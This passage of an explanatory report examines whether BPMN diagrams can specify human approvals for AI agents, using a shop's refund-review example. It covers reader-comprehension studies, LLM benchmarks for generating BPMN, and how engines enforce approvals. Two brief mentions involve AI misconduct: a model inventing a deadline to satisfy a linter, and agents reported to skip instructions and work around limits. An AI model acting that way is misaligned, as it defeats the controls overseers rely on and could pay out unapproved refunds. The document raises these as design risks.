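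These canvases also have no common standard. Agent Builder could export a workflow as program code, so a developer can keep it running, but a domain expert who relied on the drawing loses that drawing. In OpenAI's forum, under *Deprecation notice*, a developer who had used the canvas for several clients wrote that running the software himself would make it "economically unviable". Lebedel, whose company sells software for connecting agents to other programs, says that permissions and audit history don't move with the workflow to a new tool. A shop might therefore have to save its record of who approved which refund separately.

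A company can close a product for many reasons, so the closures are only weak evidence that developers don't need diagrams. They are better evidence against recording a long-lived agreement in one vendor's private notation. Another vendor's editor can at least open a BPMN file, even if the file needs some changes before the new engine can run the process.

### Out-of-date diagrams and explanations on request

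Supporters of code also point out that diagrams go out of date. A drawing from a workshop can stay on the wall for years while developers change the process. The program can't go out of date in this way because it is what runs.

This criticism is fair when a BPMN diagram only documents a process. If an engine runs the model, a developer can't move the payment ahead of the review without changing the diagram, although a label can still stop matching the condition hidden behind it. A written policy has the same weakness when a separate program enforces the limit. Developers can generate a new diagram from their code at any time, but it may leave out the approval. LangGraph allows interrupts anywhere in the code, so the one inside `pay_refund` would not appear as a separate step.

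The newest argument is that domain experts no longer need to read the specification, because a language model can explain the code to them. A clerk could ask, "When can the agent pay €500 without me?", get an answer in her own terms, and then ask about vouchers or public holidays. A diagram can't answer questions, and for a long program, asking them may well be the best way for her to find a mistake.

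But she would be approving the model's explanation, not the code the shop runs. If the explanation left out the error handler around `interrupt`, she would not know. Her manager might ask a slightly different question and come away with a different idea of the process, and they would have no shared text to refer to in a dispute. A language model can explain a BPMN file just as well, and the clerk can check that explanation against the diagram. If the shop uses only code, she should also ask for test cases and watch what happens to a €500 refund that nobody approves.

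### BPMN beside state machines and behaviour trees

In robotics, outside the market for business software, Filippone and colleagues modelled 11 missions, such as delivering food in a hospital, in BPMN and three other notations. Engineers often write two of these, state machines and behaviour trees, directly as code. A state machine lists the situations a case can be in, such as "waiting for clerk", and the events that move it between them. A behaviour tree runs through its branches repeatedly, and each step returns success, failure or "running". The fourth notation, the hierarchical task network, breaks a large task into smaller ones according to planning rules.

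BPMN was the only one of the four with dedicated symbols for human work, messages and time limits. In the others, engineers have to program these inside a state or a step. Filippone and colleagues warn that people may then think a model is complete when important behaviour is somewhere else. For example, a drawing of the agent's tools would show `pay_refund` as a payment, with no clerk.

Behaviour trees also make approvals harder to model, because a step returns "failure" both when a condition doesn't hold and when something breaks. If a developer modelled the clerk's review as a step, it would return "failure" for both a rejected refund and a crashed approval screen, and the developer would need extra steps to tell them apart.

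BPMN has no built-in way to interrupt a task and later resume it from the same point. It also handles very frequent events badly, and its diagrams become large when they cover every detail. Interruptions, frequent events and fine detail are roughly the conditions inside an agent's loop, where the agent may change its plan after every tool call.

The comparison isn't entirely neutral, since one of the three researchers had helped to develop a BPMN tool for robots. The researchers asked 29 experts to check their findings, and most agreed, but these experts had written the works that the comparison used. Only 14 knew BPMN well enough to judge it. A few of the 29 objected that work with humans needs no special symbols, because engineers can treat it like any other action. The study compared what each notation can express, and didn't test whether nurses or warehouse staff could read the models.

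Filippone and colleagues suggest using BPMN for the overall mission and for handovers between robots and people, and state machines or behaviour trees for the details. The shop could likewise draw the clerk's review and the payment in BPMN and specify "Assess request" in a LangGraph program or a written procedure, as long as neither gives the agent access to the payment system.

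## Can domain experts read a BPMN diagram?

A BPMN diagram of the shop clerk's review and the payment helps the clerk only if she can read it. OMG wanted a notation that all business users would readily understand, and most people who think standard BPMN is enough assume that OMG succeeded. Supporters of plain text point out that a clerk can already read a written policy. People who want new symbols for agents have to assume that readers can cope with even more symbols.

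### Trained and untrained readers

The experiment closest to the clerk's situation is more than ten years old. Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues (2012), in *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions*, compared BPMN with written use cases. A use case describes the normal course of the work in numbered sentences and lists what can go wrong in separate extensions. In this format, the refund process could look like this:

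The agent reads the request, checks the order, and proposes a refund. A clerk reviews the proposal. The shop then pays the refund and notifies the customer.

2a. The refund is €200 or less.
    2a1. The process continues at step 4.
3a. No clerk answers within 24 hours.
    3a1. The supervisor reviews the proposal instead.
3b. The clerk or supervisor rejects the proposal.
    3b1. The shop sends a refusal, and the process ends.
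```

All 196 participants were students. The 129 in Eindhoven and 26 in Berlin were postgraduates trained in process models, and they stood in for business analysts. The other 41, who studied various subjects in Sydney, stood in for business users without training in flowcharts. The researchers recruited these 41 through notices in cafeterias and paid them 20 Australian dollars each.

Everyone worked through a booklet about the project office of an invented financial company. They first read background material that didn't describe the office's processes, then answered six multiple-choice questions about those processes, such as "What happens if stakeholders change the project scope?" These answers showed how much they could guess. They then read the processes in one notation, chosen at random, and answered the same questions. Finally, they read the processes in the other notation and answered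 the questions a third time.

The table shows the average number of correct answers out of six:

| Readers | First notation | Before reading | After the first notation | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, Sydney | Text (22 people) | 1.86 | 2.68 | 3.55 |
| Untrained, Sydney | BPMN (19) | 2.05 | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Trained, Eindhoven | Text (55) | 1.78 | 2.73 | 3.16 |
| Trained, Eindhoven | BPMN (74) | 1.96 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
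| Trained, Berlin | Text (13) | 1.62 | 2.77 | 2.85 |
| Trained, Berlin | BPMN (13) | 1.77 | 2.85 | 2.54 |

The untrained readers gained 0.82 correct answers from the text, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but only 0.42 from the diagrams, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Trained readers gained significantly from both. Ottensooser and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but dividing each gain by the spread of the scores gives a rough estimate. For untrained readers, the gain was about 0.9 standard deviations from the text and 0.3 from the diagrams. In Eindhoven, it was about 0.8 from the text and 1.2 from the diagrams.

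The experiment doesn't show that text is better for untrained readers. When Ottensooser and colleagues compared the two gains, the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). With only 19 untrained people reading the diagrams first, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Individual gains ranged from −3 to 5 answers, so a reliable test of a difference as small as 0.4 would need roughly 200 people in each group. The trained readers' apparent preference for diagrams is also uncertain, because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054) and came entirely from Eindhoven.

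Readers who started with the text learned more when they then saw the diagrams, whether they had training (p = 0.007) or not (p < 0.001). The untrained readers gained another 0.87 answers, about twice what the other untrained group had gained from seeing the diagrams first. When the text came after the diagrams, untrained readers barely improved and trained readers did slightly worse.

Practice can't explain this, because both groups answered the questions equally often. Perhaps people use the text to work out what the symbols mean, and then use the diagram to see how the steps fit together. Whatever the reason, the shop should probably give the clerk the written policy before the diagram.

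Even the best group averaged only 3.55 correct answers on the six questions. If a clerk understood the refund process that poorly, her signature on the diagram would be weak evidence that it was correct.

The shop also can't tell whether she understands the diagram by asking if she feels comfortable with it. In the experiment, people who said they were comfortable with flowcharts did no better than the others, but those who said they often worked with them did. Keen readers of fiction learned more from the text and less from the diagrams.

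### What helps readers, and what doesn't

Figl (2017), in *Comprehension of Procedural Visual Business Process Models*, reviewed 40 studies that tested people's understanding of process diagrams and seven that asked only for their opinions. She counts the experiment by Ottensooser and colleagues as evidence that diagrams are superior to text, but its results don't support a claim that strong. Rodrigues and colleagues, whose study is also in her review, found that experienced people understood BPMN better than text, while inexperienced people understood both equally well.

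Training does seem to help, but years of experience are a poor measure of it. Mendling, Strembeck and Recker (2012) proposed a test of modelling knowledge in *Factors of Process Model Comprehension*, one of the studies Figl covers. In six of the eight studies that used a version of the test, people with higher scores understood diagrams better. Mendling and colleagues also found that people with a medium amount of modelling experience did better than those with very little or a great deal. Figl's review includes 18 measures of experience, most of them self-reported, and only four were clearly associated with better understanding. The shop would therefore learn more about how well a clerk can read a diagram from a few test questions than from her CV.

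Testing students may also overstate how well domain experts understand the diagrams. Students were the only participants in 29 of the 47 studies, and domain experts were the only participants in six. Many office workers in German-speaking countries learned their jobs through an apprenticeship, and in one study, people who had completed one understood process models less well than people with a university degree or a high-school diploma.

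It is unclear whether a clerk's knowledge of refunds can make up for her lack of training. Four studies found no effect of domain knowledge, but this may be because their participants all had similar amounts of it. Some studies also relied on participants to rate their own knowledge.

Familiar words may distract a reader from the arrows. Mendling and colleagues found that people understood diagrams better when the tasks were labelled with letters instead of real names. Figl suggests that readers concentrate on the structure when the labels have no meaning to think about. Two smaller studies found no such effect, so this is far from certain. Still, a clerk who sees "Review refund" and knows what a review is for might assume that the payment waits for it without checking the arrows. The shop needs real task names, but it can ask her to trace a €500 refund through the diagram so that she follows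 the arrows.

Some of Figl's findings bear directly on how to draw an approval:

- **Size.** Two large studies found that people understood bigger models less well, though a smaller one found no effect. One set of guidelines recommends at most 31 nodes. The refund process has 17, counting events, tasks and gateways, so it's small enough.
- **Loops.** In the most careful comparison, questions about the order of steps were easiest and questions about repetition were hardest. Choices and parallel paths came in between. This is a reason not to draw the agent's whole loop in a diagram meant for clerks.
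- **Gateways.** Diagrams were easier to understand if they had explicit gateways than if arrows simply split and joined at a task. Many arrows at one gateway made them harder. Colouring each pair of splitting and joining gateways helped beginners but not experts.
- **Hidden steps.** One study found that dividing large models into sub-processes helped readers. In another, people answered detailed questions better when the diagram showed everything at once. The shop should therefore probably draw the agent's ad-hoc sub-process open, with its steps visible.

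Lanes helped less than one would expect. One experiment found that removing them had no effect on comprehension, although it changed speed and problem-solving. Another found that readers did just as well when each task's label named the responsible person or department instead. A label such as "Clerk: Review refund" might therefore be as clear as a lane, and it stays with the task if somebody copies the task into another diagram.

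People tend to prefer BPMN diagrams to text when they want to understand a process, but that preference isn't evidence that they all understand a diagram the same way.

### Finding a step and judging a risk

Whether a diagram is better than text may depend on the task. *The influence of business process representation on performance of different task types* (Ritchi, Jans and colleagues, 2020) lists 18 earlier comparisons of visual and textual formats, going back to 1972. Some favoured diagrams, some favoured text, and several found no clear difference. Most tested only one kind of task, so Ritchi and colleagues tested four.

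The researchers recruited people online and kept data from 167 after excluding those who were too fast, too slow or otherwise unusual. About half came through professional networks and rated themselves as experts in process analysis and risk assessment. The rest were students who had taken courses in process analysis, auditing or accounting systems. Each person saw one business process as a BPMN diagram and another as text. The two processes were receiving goods and making a purchase, from order to payment. The researchers wrote the text from the diagrams by fixed rules, so that both versions contained the same information.

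In the first kind of task, people had to find things in the description, such as the step that follows "setting invoice as payable". In the second, they had to draw conclusions and answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". They then had to name risks in the process without looking at the description again, and finally fill in missing words from memory.

| Task and process | BPMN, experts / novices | Text, experts / novices | Effect size |
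|---|---|---|---|
| Finding steps, goods (out of 20) | 18.2 / 17.0 | 14.9 / 14.7 | 0.18 |
| Finding steps, purchase (out of 20) | 18.3 / 16.7 | 11.8 / 10.3 | 0.60 |
| Drawing conclusions, purchase (out of 10) | 7.7 / 6.9 | 6.4 / 6.1 | 0.11 |
| Filling in words, goods (out of 10) | 8.5 / 7.7 | 9.1 / 8.9 | 0.08 |
| Filling in words, purchase (out of 17) | 10.3 / 8.8 | 13.8 / 12.2 | 0.22 |

The effect size is eta squared, for which 0.06 counts as medium and 0.14 as large. The table leaves out the comparisons with no significant difference, which were drawing conclusions about the goods process and naming risks in either process.

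Diagrams were clearly better for finding steps, and the advantage was larger in the more complex purchasing process, where experts took 7.8 minutes with the diagram and 10.7 with the text. Diagrams also helped people draw correct conclusions about the purchasing process, although this took them longer than with the text.

The advantage of text in the memory task is less impressive because the missing words came from the text version, so people who had read it had already seen the exact sentences. A clerk also doesn't need to memorize the refund policy as long as she can look it up.

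The results for finding steps don't contradict those from Sydney, because even the novices in this experiment had taken relevant courses. The experiment suggests what a trained clerk could use a diagram for. BPMN would probably help her quickly answer "Who reviews a €500 refund?", which requires finding a step. It might help a little with "Can the shop ever pay €500 without a review?", which requires following every path and drawing a conclusion. Neither format had an advantage for questions about risks, such as "What could go wrong with this process?"

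That last question matters a great deal for an AI agent, because the biggest risk may be something missing from the diagram, such as a way to issue vouchers. Safeguards in a process, such as the clerk's review, are called controls. Ritchi and colleagues report that in a 2009 experiment by Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau on noticing missing controls, a flowchart with text worked better than text alone. Like the Sydney results, this supports giving readers both.

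### Common symbols and the ones an approval needs

A clerk doesn't need to know all of BPMN, and most people who draw diagrams use only part of it. In *How Much Language Is Enough?*, zur Muehlen and Recker (2008) counted the symbols in 120 diagrams. They got 57 of the diagrams from the web, 37 from consulting projects and 26 from participants in their seminars.

BPMN had 50 symbols at the time. The average diagram used nine different symbols, but two diagrams with nine each typically shared only four or five. Someone who has learned to read one team's diagrams may therefore find several unfamiliar symbols in another team's. Only four symbols appeared in more than half of the diagrams: the task, the arrow between tasks, and the plain start and end events. As with words in a natural language, people used a few symbols constantly and most hardly ever.

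Zur Muehlen and Recker acknowledge that their sample wasn't representative, but a much larger study had similar results. Compagnucci, Corradini and colleagues collected 54,500 models for *A Study on the Usage of the BPMN Notation* and kept 39,695 after removing duplicates and empty files. BPMN had grown by then, and they distinguished 267 elements, counting every combination of markers separately. Arrows, lanes, end events, exclusive gateways and plain tasks were among the most common in ordinary process models.

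Many of these models came from students and training courses, so the count partly reflects what beginners draw. The popularity of the plain task is still a bad sign for approvals, because it has no corner icon to show whether a person or a program does the work. People used to such diagrams may never have had to notice the human figure on "Review refund".

zur Muehlen and Recker concluded that training should start with the common symbols. *The Right Amount of BPMN* (2008) found this sensible and summed up the advice as learning about a dozen symbols. Others objected strongly. Method and Style's *On How Much BPMN Do You Need* compared it to claiming that e, t, a, o, i and n are the letters one really needs to write English.

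In zur Muehlen and Recker's ranking, the events for timeouts, cancellations and errors fall into the least used group, which they call "overhead". *How Much BPMN Do You Need?*, an article for a company that sells BPMN training, objects that without these events an analyst can't draw what happens when a customer cancels an order or nobody completes a step by its deadline. It also argues that BPMN is more useful than an ordinary flowchart because of these events.

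Both sides are right, because the counts show which symbols people have probably seen before, while the objection concerns which symbols they need. This is a problem for an approval with a deadline, because the clerk has to understand a symbol she has probably never seen. The refund diagram uses 11 different symbols even if all tasks count as one, which is already more than the average diagram in the 2008 count.

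The later chapter *We Still Don't Know How Much BPMN Is Enough* (zur Muehlen and Recker, 2013) reports that their count of symbols led to a modelling standard in the US government and influenced the next version of BPMN. However, the count can't show whether people understand the symbols. A rare symbol may be easy to explain, and people may misread a common one such as the exclusive gateway.

### Reading an approval with a deadline

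The clerk and her manager should be able to answer at least these questions before they agree to the refund process:

| Question | What they have to notice |
|---|---|
| Who reviews a €500 refund? | The label and human figure on "Review refund" |
| Does anyone review a refund of exactly €200? | The word "over", and the default arrow |
| What happens if no clerk answers? | Where the arrow from the clock leads |
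| Can the clerk still approve after the deadline? | Whether the circle around the clock is solid or dashed |
| Can the agent pay a refund itself? | That "Pay refund" is outside the agent's box |

An untrained reader could probably answer the first question mostly from the label. The third is also fairly easy if she realises that the clock means a deadline. But nothing about a dashed circle suggests that the clerk's task stays open, so she can't answer the fourth question unless somebody tells her what the outline means. If she guesses wrong, she may approve a process in which the shop can pay a refund twice. The letter codes that Ait and colleagues propose would be at least as hard to guess.

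The last question is different because the answer depends on what isn't in the box. She has to notice that the box has no payment step and trust that the developers haven't hidden one inside another tool. More training in BPMN would only help her notice the missing step.

The simplest remedy is to write the difficult parts on the diagram. The timer could have the label "No answer after 24 hours: supervisor takes over", and the payment could have a note that the shop never pays more than €200 without approval. This makes the diagram slightly more crowded, and the developers have to keep the words consistent with the settings behind the symbols. But a clerk who reads "supervisor takes over" and sees an arrow leading straight to the payment has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong, which she might miss if the diagram showed only a clock.

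### An experiment that would settle the question

The existing experiments leave much untested. Most participants were students. Most of the questions they answered were about the order of steps or the content of the process, and few were about who has to approve what. The main experiments also used ordinary office processes, in which no AI agent chose its own steps.

A better experiment would recruit people who handle refunds, insurance claims or purchases for a living and have never studied process modelling. It would give them the refund process in one of five forms:

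1. The written policy alone.
2. The BPMN diagram alone.
3. The policy first, then the diagram.
4. The policy and the diagram, after half an hour of training on gateways, timers and the agent's box.
5. The policy and the diagram, with a language model that answers questions about them.

Each person would check several versions of the process, some correct and some with one planted fault. For example, the timer could lead straight to the payment, the clerk's task could stay open after the supervisor takes over, or "Pay refund" could be inside the agent's box. Participants would keep the documents in front of them, as they would at work.

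The text would need the same faults as the diagram, and some would be easier to spot in the text. "If no clerk answers within 24 hours, pay the refund" is obviously wrong to anyone who knows the shop's rules, while the same mistake in the diagram is one arrow in the wrong place. A path that skips the review might be easier to find in the diagram, because in the text it could depend on three sentences in different sections.

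The main result would be the share of faults that people find. The researchers should also count false alarms, since a clerk who objects to every version would find every fault. The diagram is supposed to help domain experts and developers agree, so both groups should answer the same questions about who approves what, such as a €500 refund at the weekend. Their answers could differ even if everyone feels sure they understand the diagram.

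In some of the cases, the language model should give the fifth group a wrong explanation. If people accept it even though the diagram shows otherwise, then an explanation on request can't replace being able to read the diagram. If they notice the mistake, the diagram was useful for checking the explanation.

Suppose people find 50% of the faults with one form and 70% with another. If each person judged only one faulty version, the study would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level. That is far more than the 19 and 22 untrained readers in Sydney, and working professionals are expensive to recruit. Having each person judge several versions would reduce the number needed. A cheaper study could begin with the first and third groups, because most organisations will have a written policy anyway and need to know whether the diagram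 adds anything.

The researchers should test everyone again after about three months, because a clerk may learn in half an hour what a dashed circle means and forget it before the next change to the process. If only the trained group found clearly more faults than the people with the policy alone, and lost most of that benefit within three months, the shop would have to repeat the training before the clerk approved each new version. If the diagram added nothing even after training, the developers could keep it for their own use and ask the clerk to approve the written policy and a set of test cases.

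## Can domain experts write one, and can a language model help?

A clerk who can read the refund diagram can object to it, but a shared language also needs both domain experts and modellers to write in it. In practice, usually only the modellers do. In *The effect of tangible media on individuals in business process modeling*, Lübbe and Weske (2011) describe how a trained modeller, typically an outside consultant, normally interviews the domain expert or runs a workshop, then draws the model in specialised software and sends the expert a printout to comment on.

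Information can be lost at each of these steps. The clerk may mention that a supervisor takes over after a day, and the consultant may leave this out because it seems minor. The clerk then has to notice that it is missing from a diagram based on the consultant's summary.

Professional models have faults too. *BPMN Assistant* (Licardo, Tanković and Etinger, 2025) reports that Leopold and colleagues analysed 585 BPMN models from industry and found persistent problems with splits and joins, message flows and the division of models into parts. The paper gives no error rates, so reviewers can use this finding only to decide where to look. A wrong diamond at a split or join is the kind of error that would leave the €150 refund waiting forever.

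### Clerks with plastic tiles

Lübbe and Weske made plastic tiles in the shapes of BPMN symbols, which people can write on and move around a table. They tested the tiles on 17 trainee clerks, aged 19 to 21, at a trade school in Potsdam. Everyone first read a two-page introduction and saw a sample model for cooking pasta. Each clerk then described one process in an ordinary interview and another with the tiles, in random order. The processes were buying a flat screen for a company's entrance and inviting bids for a new warehouse. The interviewer asked the same six questions both times.

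| Average per clerk | With tiles | Interview only |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 19.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time spent silent | 5.5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Corrections to their own account | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Possible problems named | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Planted mistakes found in another model afterwards (out of 7) | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The differences in silence and corrections were statistically significant, but those in the last two rows were not. Clerks with tiles also corrected themselves nearly three times as often per minute, so longer sessions don't fully explain the difference in corrections. These corrections are the best argument for letting experts lay out the process themselves, because the experts notice mistakes while the person who can fix the model is still in the room.

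However, Lübbe and Weske didn't compare the finished models with correct ones, so the clerks may have corrected some mistakes and left others. Using the tiles also didn't make them better reviewers. The trainee office clerks reported more new insights than the trainee industrial clerks, but found only 2.3 of the 14 mistakes planted across both tests, against 5.3. (Some of these "mistakes" were debatable.)

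### From a description to a diagram

Domain experts can also write BPMN with help from a language model. *生成AIを活用した大学業務プロセスモデリング支援システムの内製開発* (Kobayashi [小林], 2026) describes a system that Kagawa University in Japan built because staff who knew the work found it hard to learn a modelling language. Staff describe a process by who, what, when, where, why and how, and an AI draws the BPMN diagram. SAP sells a similar feature, partly as a way for "non-technical users to contribute".

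The most direct method is to have the language model write the BPMN file. The model has to give every element a unique identifier and correctly identify the two elements that each arrow connects, so a small mistake can make the file unusable.

Other tools have the language model write in a simpler format, which an ordinary program converts to BPMN. BPMN Assistant, built by Licardo and colleagues, uses nested lists in JSON, a common data format. Steps in a list happen in order, and a gateway contains a list for each branch. The program adds most of the arrows. It also checks for duplicate identifiers, broken connections and missing start events, and sends any errors back to the language model to fix.

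A simpler format may be unable to express what the expert wants. BPMN Assistant lists start, end and intermediate events as supported elements, but not boundary events such as the 24-hour limit on "Review refund". The tool has a timer that sits between two steps, but putting it before the supervisor's review would make every case on that path wait a full day.

Users can also repair a process model through dialogue, for example by typing "the supervisor should take over after a day". Some tools then have the language model rewrite the whole process, but BPMN Assistant has it choose from five editing operations, such as adding or moving an element, and leaves the rest unchanged. This matters for approvals because a clerk who asks for one change shouldn't have to recheck the whole diagram. In a test with 40 change requests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 85% of cases with either method. DeepSeek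 V3 succeeded in 50% with the editing operations and 8% when it rewrote the BPMN file.

### The refund process in ProMoAI

ProMoAI, which Kourani, Berti and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Business Process Modeling*, goes furthest in ruling out structural errors. Its intermediate form is the Partially Ordered Workflow Language (POWL). Every POWL model is sound, meaning roughly that every step is reachable and every case can finish. ProMoAI works as follows:

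1. The user describes the process in ordinary language.
2. ProMoAI adds instructions, an explanation of POWL, worked examples and common mistakes to avoid.
3. The language model writes a short Python program, using only a few permitted functions.
4. ProMoAI checks that the program contains nothing else, runs it, and checks the resulting model.
5. If something fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
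6. ProMoAI converts the result to BPMN, and the user can ask for changes in words.

For a shortened refund process, the program in step 3 could be:

```python
assess = gen.activity("Assess request")
review = gen.activity("Review refund")
pay    = gen.activity("Pay refund")
refuse = gen.activity("Send refusal")

decision = gen.xor(pay, refuse)
large    = gen.partial_order(dependencies=[(review, decision)])
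route    = gen.xor(pay.copy(), large)
model    = gen.partial_order(dependencies=[(assess, route)])
```

`xor` creates a choice, and `partial_order` sets which step comes first. After the assessment, the shop either pays at once or has the refund reviewed, and the review leads to payment or refusal. The language model can't join the two branches of a choice with a plus sign by mistake, because it never draws the joins. It needs `pay.copy()` because POWL doesn't allow the same part to appear twice. If the language model omits the copy and doesn't fix this when asked, ProMoAI makes the copy.

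The program doesn't contain the €200 limit, the clerk or the deadline because this version of ProMoAI covers only the order of steps. Kourani and colleagues list data and roles as future work. Most of what makes "Review refund" an approval step would have to go into labels, or a developer would have to add it later.

ProMoAI also instructs the language model to act as a process owner who can fill gaps in the description. This is useful if a clerk forgets to mention the refusal letter, but the model could also add a plausible approval rule that nobody at the shop chose.

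In this 2024 benchmark of 20 processes, the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.93 for how well its processes matched simulated cases, compared with 0.98 for the reference process models. Language models have changed a great deal since, but people still have to validate the result, as *Process Modeling With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, advises. *Pragmos* (2026) notes that ProMoAI's users see only the finished process model, and argues that business analysts should be able to follow each modelling step.

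### Valid diagrams and correct ones

A BPMN file is valid if it follows the rules of the format, so that software can open it. Language models have improved much more clearly at writing valid files than at writing correct ones, which also describe the process the expert meant.

In *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models from 2024 and 2025 on 105 process descriptions, allowing one attempt to repair each invalid file. Six of the models, most of them small, produced so few valid files that the researchers dropped them from the comparison. The better models followed BPMN's rules well and produced readable diagrams, but human experts were modestly better at capturing the meaning of the descriptions.

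By autumn 2026, language models had little trouble producing valid BPMN. In *tok*, Deja (2026) gave four models one page of instructions and up to four attempts at each of 87 descriptions, and all four produced a valid file for every description. Deja's own simpler notation, also called tok, made Claude Sonnet 5.5's output about two-thirds shorter, but the models were slightly less reliable with it because it was new to them. Intermediate forms now seem more useful for saving time and making edits than for avoiding invalid files.

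| Benchmark | Test | Usable files | Match with a reference model (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licardo and colleagues, January 2026 version | 9 models, 60 descriptions | 98% written directly, 99.6% through JSON | Similarity 0.70 written directly, 0.72 through JSON |
| Deja, October 2026 | 4 models, 87 descriptions | 100% written directly | Flow F1 of 0.35 to 0.54 written directly |

Licardo and colleagues' similarity score depends on how many symbols and arrows would have to change to turn the generated diagram into the reference. Flow F1 measures whether the activities follow each other in the same order as in the reference. Missing and extra connections both lower the Flow F1 score.

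A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the process is wrong, because Deja's program matches activities by the words in their names and could treat "Approve refund" and "Sign off repayment" as different steps. Two competent people may also draw the same text differently. None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026. Even so, when all the files were valid, they often differed considerably from the reference, so a valid file isn't evidence that the shop has the process it wanted.

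Licardo and colleagues report that Hörner and colleagues found in user studies that generated models can match experts' work in meaning for simple and moderately complex processes, but that highly complex ones still benefit from an expert. The refund process is small enough to be in the easier group.

*A Multi-Layered AI Pipeline for BPMN Generation from Natural Language* (Rancea, Anghel and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into stages. One stage replaces pronouns, so that "He validates it" becomes "The manager validates the invoice", which helps to assign an approval to the right person. The system identified relations between steps with 90.7% accuracy. The refund process has 18 arrows. If each had a 90.7% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 18 would be right only about 17% of the time (0.907¹⁸).

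### "Large refunds need sign-off"

Suppose the clerk tells a language model, "Large refunds need sign-off." It finds the €200 limit and the clerk's role in the shop's written policy, but the rule that a supervisor takes over after 24 hours exists only in the clerk's head. The generated model has this part in the middle:

```
{Over €200?}  no   -> {merge}
              yes  -> [Clerk: Review refund] -> {Approved?}
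```

The diagram is valid and matches what the clerk said, but it lacks the timer and the supervisor's review. If nobody picks up a €500 refund, the customer waits until somebody notices.

| Check | Does it catch the missing deadline? |
|---|---|
| XML schema, which checks the file format | No |
| Linter, which looks for breaches of modelling rules | No, unless the shop adds its own rule |
| Proof that no large refund goes out unapproved | No, because none does |
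| Simulation in which clerks always answer | No |
| Simulation in which nobody answers | Yes |
| Retelling that repeats "large refunds need sign-off" | No |
| Retelling that describes every wait | Probably, if the clerk reads it carefully |

A linter is good at finding a different kind of mistake, such as a missing end event or an arrow to nowhere. Deja put 1,411 faults like these into process models. An XML schema and the linter bpmnlint together flagged 85.8% of them, and tok's checker flagged 98.2%. The 13 kinds of fault didn't include a forgotten deadline, and BPMN doesn't require a user task to have a deadline. The shop could add a rule that flags every user task without a timer. When the rule flags a task, the language model should have to ask the clerk what happens if nobody answers, rather than make up a deadline to pass the check.

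Proving properties of the BPMN model has a similar limit. *Automatic Generation of Executable BPMN Models from Medical Guidelines* (2026) describes GIVUP, a tool that generates BPMN and checks it against temporal logic formulas. GIVUP produced valid processes for 83% of 200 descriptions. A formula requiring a supervisor to take over after 24 hours would reveal that the deadline was missing from the model, but anyone who thought of writing that formula would probably have put the deadline in the description.

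A simulation reveals the problem in the refund process only if someone simulates a clerk who never answers and checks where the case ends up. In one of Deja's demonstrations, every activity took a random time averaging ten minutes, and the program ran 500 cases through each process. With those settings, every clerk eventually answers, so the faulty refund process would look fine.

Retelling the BPMN model in plain words is promising, but Rancea and colleagues say that current systems rarely use it as a check. The wording matters a lot. A clerk would probably agree with "a clerk signs off large refunds" but is more likely to object to "the refund waits for a clerk, with no time limit, and nobody else is told". The program that writes the retelling should see only the generated BPMN model, because a language model that has also seen the clerk's original sentence may repeat it. An automatic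 comparison with that sentence wouldn't catch the missing time limit, since the sentence doesn't mention one.

Similarity scores barely register the mistake. The full refund process has 17 symbols and 18 arrows, and the faulty one has 15 and 16. By Licardo and colleagues' formula, with all the names matching, the similarity is:

1 − 4 / (35 + 31) ≈ 0.94

That is well above the benchmark's best average of 0.80. A much more dangerous version, in which the timer leads straight to the payment, also scores about 0.94. So the shop couldn't tell from a higher benchmark score whether the approval works.

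The easiest remedy is to ask better questions before generating a diagram. For every approval, the language model could prompt the expert to specify who may decide, what that person will see, how long the case may wait, and what happens after a rejection or no answer. Repeating the exercise may also help. In the tile experiment, clerks named an average of 3.2 possible problems in their second session, up from 2.3 in their first, although the second session was about a different process. Lübbe and Weske suggest that the clerks expected the question and took more time over it.

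### If a language model can translate, why keep BPMN?

Those who would drop BPMN can argue that it was useful when people had to translate a process into a program. Now the clerk can describe the process in her own words, one language model can write the program, and another can explain it to her. Code can also lack a deadline, and a test in which nobody answers works just as well on code. If she can't reliably read the diagram, as the experiments with untrained readers suggest, it is one more document that can be wrong. A small shop with one approval may well be better off with a written policy and a few tests, or even a written procedure that the agent follows for the preparatory work.

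The other answer is that easy translation makes a fixed text between the plain-language rule and the program more valuable. Two language models may turn "large refunds need sign-off" into different programs, but a BPMN file stays the same until somebody changes it. BPMN also has a symbol for approvals, so an ordinary program can list every user task, find those without deadlines, and search for paths from a large refund to "Pay refund" that avoid a review. The same search is much harder in general-purpose code, where an approval can be anywhere and take many forms. Flowable accepts that AI agents can write BPMN workflows but says that specialised engines should run them.

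The second answer is stronger for processes that have several approvals or that many people will change over the years. But it means using BPMN for a different purpose than OMG intended. The clerk has to answer questions that software can derive from the diagram, such as what should happen to a €500 refund when every clerk is on holiday. She no longer has to write the diagram, or even read all of it.

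## Does the diagram bind the agent?

Software can read the refund diagram to work out what should happen to a €500 refund, but whether the agent has to comply depends on how the shop uses the diagram.

The shop may keep the diagram as documentation. The developers then write the agent separately, and nothing connects their code to the diagram. If the code lets the agent pay a €500 refund without a clerk's review, the diagram will still show a user task called "Review refund".

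The shop may instead give the process model to the agent as text. Fillies and colleagues see a process model as a source of knowledge about roles, business objects and related processes that a general language model lacks. The refund model, for example, includes the supervisor's role and when a case should go to her. But her review is then one more instruction, and agents skip some instructions in benchmarks of written procedures. Agents have also occasionally worked around limits that existed only as instructions.

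An engine can also run the model. "Pay refund" then starts when a token reaches it, regardless of what the agent has concluded. Fillies and colleagues use the same model for both purposes, so the agent can read it for context while the engine enforces the order. This seems sensible, since an agent that expects a review can collect the evidence for it. However, only the engine can stop a payment, and it can do so only if the agent has no other way to make one.

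### Who holds the key to the payment system

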